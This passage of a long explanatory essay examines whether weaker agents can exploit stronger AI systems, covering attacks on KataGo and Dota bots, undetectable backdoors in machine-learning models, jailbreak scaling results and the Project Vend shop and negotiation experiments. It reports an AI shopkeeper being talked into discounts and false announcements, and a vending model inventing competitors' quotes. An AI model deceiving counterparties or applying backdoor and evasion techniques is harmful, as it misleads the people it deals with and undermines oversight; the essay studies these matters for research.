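One later result suggests that a network's design still affects how vulnerable it is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju and colleagues used a million games between strong human players to train two networks, one purely convolutional and one that alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. On 24 recorded games involving the original adversary, their measure of the attack's chance of success was about 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the mixed network, which was also the stronger player. But recorded games test a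 program only against a fixed attack, and Tseng and colleagues' repairs also did well on that kind of test.

KataGo itself has changed considerably. A release in October 2025 added an optional feature for analysing games, which lets KataGo use a good move it had overlooked when the user steps back to an earlier position. This helps someone who is already exploring a blind spot, but it doesn't show KataGo where its blind spots are. In May 2026, KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) announced experimental support for training transformers. The developers later released a transformer network, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that it gives much stronger analysis, "with fewer misreads in complicated fights". AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's games, was describing ordinary use, not tests against an adversary.

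Older designs also remain in use. In September 2026, *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, used a recent version of the KataGo software with a convolutional network of the same design as the two Tseng and colleagues attacked. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Go Magic's interview with KataGo's creator, includes circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

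As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from training a new adversary against any KataGo network released after May 2024. The newer networks may resist ring attacks better, but there is no direct evidence either way.

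## What repeated trials against an unchanging opponent give a weaker agent

The Go adversaries trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses however often the same trick beat it. Such access would help a weaker agent in almost any contest, but much of the advantage disappears if the opponent remembers its defeats and adapts.

### Copies, resets and unlimited questions

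Suppose a strong amateur plays a Go champion who forgets each game when it ends. The amateur has 1,000 unusual plans, and only one works. Finding it takes at most 1,000 games, and after that the amateur can win every time. A champion with a normal memory might lose to the plan once or twice, then study the games and work out a reply.

Even the forgetful champion would be harder to exploit than KataGo was. People vary their moves, so the amateur couldn't win by replaying a game they had already won. The amateur also couldn't look up the champion's judgement of any position, start with an easier version of the champion, or play a million games. Nobody has searched for flaws in a human player as thoroughly as in KataGo, so the lack of a known exploit against top professionals is weak evidence that none exists. Fraudsters do get a limited form of repeated trials, because they can refine a story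 on one target after another, and each new target hears it for the first time.

Returning to the middle of a game can help even more than restarting it. If a trap needs ten correct moves in a row, with ten options for each, trying whole sequences could take 10 billion games. An attacker who can go back to any position and tell whether the last move helped needs at most 100 tries.

Practising in private also lets a player learn an opponent's bias before the opponent can change it. It takes about 200 rounds to be fairly confident that the biased rock-paper-scissors agent plays rock 40% of the time and not a third. If the agent switched its favourite move every 50 rounds, a player who only counted moves would usually spot each bias too late to use it. A player with a copy of the agent could run it 200 times before the first real round and know the bias from the start.

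### The diagonal argument

When the attacker can run a copy of a predictor, a short proof guarantees that an exploit exists, however good the predictor is. Let p be a program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and always predicts the same next digit for the same string. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, builds a sequence that p gets wrong at every step:

1. Run p on the empty string and write down the opposite of its prediction.
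2. Run p on that digit and write down the opposite of its new prediction.
3. Carry on in the same way, always giving p everything written so far.

As a formula, each digit is xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁…xₙ).

For example, let p predict whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It starts by predicting 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then predicts 1, so the next digit is 0. That makes a tie again, so the sequence repeats 1, 0 forever. A child would spot the pattern, but p never gets a digit right. A better program would detect the alternation, but the same three steps would produce a different sequence that it always got wrong.

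The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction, as Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff induction* (2026). No program can learn to predict every sequence that programs can generate, because one of those sequences is built from the predicting program's own code to contradict its predictions.

Giving probabilities instead of firm predictions doesn't solve the problem. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, argued that no forecasting method can be calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes, and the statistician Philip Dawid gave a different proof the same year. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*,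 gives the construction, in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. It then rains on every day with a 30% forecast and on no day with a 70% forecast.

### What the attacker needs to know

The diagonal argument doesn't let just any weak agent beat a strong one, because the attacker has to know each prediction before choosing the next digit. The program that generates Legg's sequence contains the whole predictor plus a few extra instructions, so it needs at least as much computation as the predictor does.

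Legg also proves a result that favours the stronger agent. If a predictor can eventually learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate, only a program longer than n bits can generate a sequence that defeats it. A short program with no access to the predictor therefore can't fool it forever. However, such a predictor must itself be about n bits long.

A weaker agent can avoid the computing requirement if it has access to a copy of the opponent that somebody else runs, such as a public online service. It can ask for the predictions in advance, store the resulting sequence, and replay it later with almost no computation. If it can reset the opponent, it doesn't need a copy. In a ten-round guessing game, each practice game reveals at least one more of the predictions it needs, so it needs at most ten practice games to prepare a perfect score.

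An opponent that remembers earlier games stops this replay, because those games become part of the history it uses to predict and may change its next predictions. But learning alone doesn't protect it against an attacker who has a copy with the same memories. The proof already covers programs that learn, because p can use everything that has happened so far in any way.

Randomizing is a better defence. If the predictor makes random choices, the attacker can only pick the digit that the predictor is less likely to guess. Legg notes that this can limit the predictor to guessing about half the digits correctly. That is still much safer than being predictable, as in rock-paper-scissors. The defence fails if the attacker can reproduce the random choices. Many programs generate them from a starting number, or seed, and anyone who has the code and the seed can work them all out.

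Randomizing helps forecasters in the same way. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that a forecaster who randomizes can become calibrated to within any chosen tolerance, even if the adversary sees everything except the latest random draw. The guarantee fails if the adversary sees that draw too. The random choice can be between two neighbouring values, such as 49% and 51%, which stops the adversary from knowing which side of 50% the forecast will fall on. V'yugin proves that some error remains if the possible forecasts stay a fixed distance apart. With a gap of two percentage points, the adversary can keep pushing the average error back up to at least half a percentage point.

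Gupta and Ramdas also found a method that needs no randomness. The forecaster names two neighbouring values, and only the one closer to the outcome counts. On a scale with ten values, after 1,000 forecasts, the calibration error can exceed a tolerance of five percentage points by at most one point. The original adversary depends on a sharp boundary at 50%, which naming two values blurs. Garrabrant and colleagues' market avoids a similar problem by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change.

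### Thousands of people against one Dota 2 bot

Most people who look for flaws in a system can't copy it or reset it to a chosen position. They can still share what they find, as players did with two programs that OpenAI built for the video game Dota 2. Normally, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a character called a hero, and each side also has a steady supply of weak computer-controlled fighters called creeps.

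OpenAI's first bot played a one-on-one version of the game. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), it beat Sumail, a leading player of that version, 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. OpenAI then set it up at an event where people played over 1,000 games and tried to win by any means they could. Three kinds of trick worked:

- The player repeatedly got newly arrived creeps to chase them, until dozens were following them around the map. Meanwhile, the bot's defensive tower gradually fell.
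- The player bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start, scored a quick kill, and used that lead to get a second.
- The player hit the bot with a damaging spell three to five times in quick succession, before either hero had grown stronger.

The last trick took a lot of skill, but the other two depended more on knowing what to do. Before the event, a professional called Pajkatt had beaten the bot with an early item purchase that it had never faced. OpenAI dealt with this by adding the purchase to the bot's training, and expected similar changes to stop the three tricks.

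The later bot, OpenAI Five, played the full team game with a limited set of heroes. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to find out how exploitable it was (OpenAI, 2019). *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 7,215 of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost the other 42. Opponents had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing. Excluding those games raises its loss rate from about 0.6% to 1%.

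GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that humans first beat the bot 459 games in, just over six hours after the public matches began. Players discussed its weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, and 29 teams eventually beat it. One team won ten games in a row. ONE Esports reports that this team spread out across the map, avoided group fights and blocked the bot's creeps from reaching the team's base. The team also used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, which the bot handled badly.

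Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. The bot had just beaten the world champions, so these players had probably found an exploit rather than simply being the better team. But Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found an easy exploit. He also acknowledged that some parts of the bot followed hand-written rules, a weakness that more training would not remove.

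OpenAI Five seems to have been harder to exploit than the one-on-one bot, perhaps partly because it trained on games with randomly varied heroes and items. But the two events tested different games, and neither was a very thorough search for weaknesses. The public played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, while the Go adversary played about a million against KataGo. Nobody trained a program to find OpenAI Five's flaws, so the low loss rate is weak evidence of what such a program would have found. Berner and colleagues also report that OpenAI Five's training ended the day after the public event, so it may have changed a little while people were playing it.

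### Two traders and a pricing rule

Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, made money from a flaw in a program run by Timber Hill, a unit of the American firm Interactive Brokers. The program automatically quoted prices at which it would buy and sell shares. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* dates their trades to between November 2007 and March 2008.

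According to TradeWinds, the program reacted to small trades just as it did to large ones. The traders bought smaller and smaller lots of rarely traded shares, which pushed up the program's price, and then sold at a profit. Here is how that could work, with invented numbers and no fees:

1. The program quotes 100 kroner for a share and raises its price by 0.1 after every purchase.
2. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100, and the price rises to 100.1.
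3. The trader makes nine more purchases of only ten shares each, and the price rises to 101.
4. The trader sells all 1,090 shares back to the program at 101.

The shares cost 109,045 kroner and sell for 110,090, a profit of 1,045. The nine small purchases account for less than a tenth of the shares but most of the price rise. If the program had changed its price in proportion to the size of each trade, the small purchases would have had almost no effect.

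Information Age reports that the two men worked out the rule independently, which suggests it was not hard to find. Larsen told a newspaper that a few trades were enough to reveal how the program behaved. Neither had a copy of the program, but its rule stayed the same long enough for them to learn it by trading. They made about $50,000 between them.

In 2010, a court convicted Veiby and Larsen of market manipulation. Veiby received a suspended 120-day sentence and a 165,000-kroner fine, and Larsen received a suspended 90-day sentence and a 105,000-kroner fine. They argued that predicting how a program will react isn't manipulation. According to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*, they won their appeal, prosecutors then appealed, and the Supreme Court cleared them by three votes to two. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* describes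 the Supreme Court case as the traders' own appeal but gives the same outcome. It adds that two expert witnesses had called their methods common market practice.

Timber Hill's program could price shares much faster than a person, but like KataGo, it couldn't analyze why its opponent was behaving so oddly.

### Cuckoos and their hosts

In nature, exploits can last for a very long time. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick hatches and pushes out the host's eggs and young. The Naked Scientists' *Crafty cuckoos in coevolution arms race* explains that the host then works hard to feed the intruder and may lose the chance to breed again. Over many generations, many hosts have become better at spotting strange eggs, but cuckoos also evolve, and their eggs come to look more like the hosts' own.

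In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs discussed why one side might get ahead in such a contest. Under their "life-dinner principle", natural selection should improve rabbits' escapes faster than foxes' attacks, because a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal. With parasites, the attacker can have more to lose. *Frozen Evolution* explains that failure is usually worse for the parasite than infection is for the host. A cuckoo chick dies if its host rejects it, but a host that accepts one may still raise other broods.

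Dawkins also proposed the rare-enemy principle, that a common species is unlikely to evolve much in response to a rare enemy. Every living cuckoo descends from a long line of cuckoos that fooled a host, while many of a host's ancestors may never have met a cuckoo. Suppose cuckoos use one nest in 100 and the host loses the whole brood each time. A host that learned to reject strange eggs could save at most 1% of its broods. If it also mistook its own eggs for a cuckoo's and lost 2% of its broods that way, it would do better to accept every egg.

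McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested the two principles with mathematical models of predators and prey. In one model, selection is stronger on the prey when

b < (ap)² × (predators / prey) × (m_predator / m_prey)

Here b is how much a predator's risk of death depends on its hunting success, a is how often each predator attacks, and p is the share of attacks that succeed. The two m terms are death rates from other causes. If a is 1, p is 0.5 and those death rates are equal, b must be below 0.25 when predators and prey are equally common. With 100 prey per predator, b must be below 0.0025. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle holds when all else is equal, but that other differences easily override it, especially the rarity of predators.

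Rarity can't explain every case, though. The Jacobin cuckoo lays a white egg among a bulbul's speckled eggs, which are half its size. National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes "meh"* reports that bulbuls accept the egg even though these cuckoos lay in about one nest in five.

A capable agent that deals with millions of people might resemble the host. Each exploiter would have a strong reason to perfect one trick, while the agent might meet that trick too rarely to justify a defence that takes a lot of resources. But the agent could change its behaviour after a single loss if it understood what had happened, whereas evolution needs many generations to change a bird's instincts.

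### Flaws that the builder plants

The people who build an agent have the most complete access to it, and they can plant a flaw instead of searching for one. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key control what a program does. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays another company to train a program that approves loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval, such as changes to the last digits of the amount requested.

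"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a builder can put a backdoor in any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, that nobody can detect just by testing it. The builder adds a component that checks the fine details of each input for a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it finds one. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. An efficient program here is one that runs in polynomial time, as with the traders in logical induction. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone create new ones. The proof assumes that signatures are hard to forge.

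Someone who could read the program might notice the added component. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for two types of simple network with one hidden layer. The builder trains the network normally, but replaces the random numbers used to set it up with numbers that contain a secret pattern. No efficient program can detect the backdoor, even with access to all the network's weights and training data, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

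An agent inspecting its own network would face the same limit, because its computing time is also limited. If the theorem applied to its network, the agent couldn't find the backdoor without solving the underlying mathematical problem, even if it were far more capable than the person with the key.

The theorem for observers who can see the whole network covers only those two simple types, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a related result for some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve differences, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The builder knows a secret set of changes that can be added to any input while barely affecting the output. This gives the builder less control than a backdoor that can produce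 any answer.

Without the secret, no efficient program can find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. An observer with unlimited computing power could find such a pair, but honestly trained networks of this type contain them too, so even that observer could do only slightly better than guessing whether someone had planted the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions. Its backdoor remains undetectable, but people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well.

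An attacker who can only mislabel some of the training examples has much less power. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't create a trigger that is easy to install but hard for a defender to learn. If training on the labelled examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many examples of the same kind can learn it by repeating the training. The proof assumes that the defender can get correctly labelled examples, which may be difficult in practice.

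### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes make a backdoor useless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered training the finished network a little more, but proved that backdoors based on signatures can survive this. Adding random noise to the inputs can work if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes might be, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it.

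Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use a different kind of randomness. They illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer is x + y if all three steps are right, which happens about 61% of the time. A user who repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer will be right at least 99% of the time, without needing to know which inputs cause errors.

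Similar methods can provably neutralize backdoors when the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. An attacker may know which input they want the program to get wrong, but can't predict the random inputs that the defender will use in its place. Any assumptions the proofs make about the program can be checked directly, but the proofs also require the correct answers to have this structure. No method of this kind can work for every distribution of data.

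*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies defence against backdoors when the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the correct function from examples. With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but becomes impossible when the possible functions are complex enough to hide how a program works.

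## What language-model agents show about capability and exploitation

Language models can read an unfamiliar proposal, reason about who made it and respond to an explanation of their mistakes. They can therefore at least consider why an opponent acts as it does, which a Go program cannot do when its opponent keeps building rings. This makes agents built on these models closer than KataGo to the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, which can follow any line of thought its opponents can. These agents have also begun to buy, sell and negotiate for people, so customers and rival agents have a reason to look for their flaws.

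### A shop that gave away its stock

In 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude language models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, helped set up the experiment, called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes, order stock, set prices and exchange messages with its customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees.

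Many customers got a better price just by pressing for one. They talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, which other people then used to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave away several items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. The cubes had started as one employee's joke, but others soon wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius offered prices without checking its costs. Its largest loss came from buying many cubes and selling them below cost.

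Claudius didn't reliably learn from these losses. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius praised the point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Unlike KataGo, Claudius could take in an explanation of its error, but the explanation had no lasting effect, perhaps partly because Claudius had trouble keeping track of past events.

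Some of Claudius's losses didn't involve tricks. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff fridge next to the shop.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could now see in its stock records what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also made it research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them, and considers this one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened shops in New York and London. The models, tools and procedures all changed, so it is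 unclear from these results how much of the improvement came from greater capability.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it was poor at catching Claudius's mistakes, just as a copy of a Go program is poor at exposing that program's weaknesses.

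Employees who tried to fool the shop's agents could still do so. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until somebody told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee then suggested "Big Mihir" instead, after a colleague, and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment had to put Cash back in charge. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

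The fall in discounts is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because employees had grown tired of asking for them and moved on to other tricks. However, Anthropic had added no special defences against manipulation in either phase. The second phase mostly shows that a better model with better business tools can become much more competent at ordinary trade and still be easy to trick.

### Lack of skill and eagerness to please

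Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training its models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, extra capability might not help much. An agent can work out how much a discount will cost and still grant it because it gives more weight to pleasing the customer. A more capable agent might notice errors such as Casper's Achilles heels and KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones, but excessive generosity is closer to a goal, and an agent has less reason to correct its goals than its errors.

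Developers can change those goals, though. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes an Andon Labs simulation in which AI-run vending businesses competed. Opus 5, a later Claude model, paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs and invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. An agent like that would probably be harder to talk into a discount, but the result doesn't show that it would recognise an illegal contract or a rigged vote.

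It is also doubtful that the people in Project Vend were the weaker side. Anthropic judged that the first Claudius did worse in important ways than a human manager would, and its customers worked for a company that builds language models. They could try one idea after another for months. Claudius presumably knew more facts than any of them, but it was worse at running a shop and judging people's motives, the skills that mattered. So the experiment is good evidence that broad knowledge doesn't make an agent hard to exploit, though it doesn't help much in predicting what happens when an agent is better than its customers at everything.

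### A market in which the stronger agents did better

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared a stronger model with a weaker one more directly. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about belongings they wanted to sell and things they might buy. Each employee was then given an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

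Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged the goods their agents had agreed to trade in one of the all-Opus markets, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

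The table shows how much difference it made to have Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Comparison | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more | 0.001 |
| Selling price of the same item (44 items) | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Selling price, estimated from all four markets | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
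| Buying price, estimated from all four markets | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average price was about $20, so an advantage of $2.50 was about an eighth of that. Some gaps were much larger: Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, so people with the weaker model couldn't make up the difference that way.

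They also seem not to have noticed it. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. A side that can't tell it is losing has no reason to change its behaviour, and exploitation depends on that behaviour staying the same.

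In Project Deal, though, the weaker side lost without noticing. The experiment shows that the stronger agent gains on average, which is close to the definition of capability. It doesn't test robustness, because no Haiku agent was looking for a flaw in Opus or had trained against it, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially adversarial. Ordinary matches also failed to reveal the large flaws in the 2016 poker programs.

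### Stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes

In most of the larger experiments from 2026, better models bargained better. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and each unit cost the seller $30 to make. A seller that agreed to supply 60 units for $1,500 would lose $300. Liang and Xu instructed both sides to reject any contract that would lose them money.

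Among three tiers of models, the weakest agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the top tier. This is good evidence that capability removes the simplest kind of exploit, in which the victim accepts a loss it could have calculated. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, found a milder version of the same pattern. The weaker models did well only when the range of prices acceptable to both sides was wide enough to make up for their poor strategies.

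An agent can avoid a loss and still get a small share of the gains from a deal. When Liang and Xu paired two OpenAI models, the more capable one got the larger share. Capability mattered less when the models came from different companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's top model, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' top models, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. A strong model can therefore have a habit that loses it much of the gains in a particular role. Liang and Xu paired only top models across companies, so they didn't test whether a much weaker buyer could have profited from the same habit.

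### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often fail to use their understanding of an opponent. In the experiment, two copies of a large Qwen model negotiated the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, delivery date and warranty, and each side cared about some more than others. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

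A skilled negotiator would use a list of the other side's priorities to concede points that matter only to the other side and demand something valuable in return. The models read the lists correctly and mentioned the right priorities in their written reasoning. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 0 is the worst acceptable deal and 1 is the ideal one. The seller's drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller, which tended to offer what the buyer wanted without getting much back.

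When both sides had to name something they would give and something they wanted in return before every offer, the deals didn't become more efficient. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. A low opening offer can therefore lower the final price even though it binds nobody, unlike the commitments Schelling described.

The models in this experiment predicted their opponents well but did not gain from it. This is a problem for the argument that a stronger agent leaves no predictable errors, because that argument assumes the agent can act on what it works out. However, the experiment used models from 2025, and training can teach a model to bargain for itself.

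### Smaller models trained to bargain

The closest test of a weaker agent against a stronger one comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, to buy products from an unchanging copy of the untrained model. If the buyer's budget was B, the seller's cost was C and they agreed on a price P, the buyer scored

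(B − P) / (B − C)

where B was greater than C. Buying at the seller's cost scored 1, while paying the whole budget or reaching no deal scored 0. The buyer lost a full point for offering more than its budget.

The model first learned to make very low opening offers, which led to many failed negotiations. It then learned to concede a little, and later to make low offers again while keeping the seller talking. In one case, it had $56 to spend on a product listed at $70. It offered $10, then $25, then $30, which it called its best offer, and the seller accepted.

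Liu and colleagues then tested the trained buyer against a seller played by GPT-5.4, a much stronger model it had not faced in training. The trained buyer averaged 0.408, compared with 0.182 when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer and −0.274 for the untrained Qwen model. The trained buyer therefore got more than twice as much out of GPT-5.4 as another copy of GPT-5.4 did, despite having less general ability.

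Whether this counts as an exploit depends on how well GPT-5.4 should have done. It never sold at a loss, because the experiment blocked any offer below the seller's cost. The trained buyer's toughness also meant that it closed only 75% of the possible deals, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. And since it had trained against a different model, it had learned to bargain hard in general, not to use a flaw specific to GPT-5.4. Training directly against GPT-5.4 might have found more to exploit. A seller could easily prevent some of the buyer's gain, though. When Liu and colleagues told a seller to refuse nearly every offer, the trained buyer averaged only 0.117.

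Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained small models as sellers, with similar results. Their trained 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.601 against two leading models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. When those two took the seller's role, they scored 0.515 and 0.504. But the small model had already scored 0.525 before any training, so although it was weaker in general, it was apparently not weaker at this task.

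One version of Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest model improved more narrowly, mainly against GPT-5.6-Terra and much less against Claude. GPT-5.6-Terra came from OpenAI, as did the models this version had trained with, so it may have learned a trick that works only on OpenAI's models, much as the Go adversary worked best against KataGo. Tabacof and Joglekar can't be sure, because they tested it against only one opponent from each company.

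### Whether larger models resist attack better

Bargaining agents mostly look for a good deal, but other researchers have studied attackers that only try to make a model fail. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, a team that included two of the Go researchers, trained models of many sizes to classify texts, for instance as spam or ordinary email, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). An attacker then tried to make the models misclassify each text by adding a short string that didn't change the right answer.

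Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. When the models had to judge whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, which had under 8 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. But on the spam task, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a third task, in which the models had to judge whether one word was longer than another.

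Adversarial training, which Tseng and colleagues had tried in Go, worked better. After five rounds of training on successful attacks, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round took more. They were also better at resisting the same kind of string when the attacker moved it slightly away from the end of the text, but no model resisted it reliably at the beginning. Like the repaired versions of KataGo, the models had learned to resist attacks close to the ones they had trained on.

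How well a larger model resists exploitation also depends on the kind of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation it takes to get a model to answer requests that it should refuse, comparing versions of one model with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. For an attack that needs a lot of computation, the amount required to succeed half the time was 20 times as high for the larger model. For an attack that needs little, it was only 2.8 times as high, and that attack still succeeded against the larger model 94% of the time within ten attempts. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters and so takes about 14 times as much computation to run, which accounts for much of the 20-fold rise.

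Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested the model Tulu 3 after each stage of its training. Further training made the model easier to attack, though its size stayed the same. The low-effort attack succeeded 50% of the time after an early stage of instruction training and 90% of the time after the last stage.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models and found that attacks succeed much less often once the target is more capable than the attacker.

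### The attacker's cost and the defender's

Attackers can also spend more computation, and Howe and colleagues found that their success rate then rises steadily, even against models with adversarial training. To compare the two sides, they worked out how much computation an attacker needs in order to succeed 2% of the time. On the spam task, the relationship was roughly

A = k × Dˢ

where D is the computation the defender spends on adversarial training, A is what the attacker needs, and k and s depend on the model. If s were 1, doubling the defender's spending would force the attacker to double theirs. For every size of model they tested, s was below 1. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much.

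That favours the attacker as long as the model stays the same size. But larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. The defender also has an advantage not reflected in the exponent, since one course of training protects against every later attack of that kind, while the attacker in these experiments had to start again with each text. The comparison covers only one method of defence, and the largest model in it had about 12 billion parameters.

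## When a capability gap would make an exploit irrelevant

An agent can have a flaw that no weaker rival ever profits from. The rival has to find the flaw, use it before the stronger agent reacts, and gain enough from it to change who comes out ahead. So someone can accept that very capable agents will have flaws and still doubt that the flaws would matter. Bales made a similar point about money pumps, noting that an agent vulnerable to one loses nothing until somebody runs it.

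### Searching without raising the alarm

Some of the best-known exploits took a lot of trial and error to find. The adversary that beat KataGo played about a million games, and the public played 459 games against OpenAI Five before anyone won. Neither program checked whether it was being tested. A more capable agent might notice the testing and fix the flaw before anyone found it.

Suppose each probe has a probability q of alerting the agent, which then fixes the flaw. If the probes are independent, the chance that n of them all go unnoticed is (1 − q)ⁿ:

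| Probes | q = 1% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | 0.005% | 37% |

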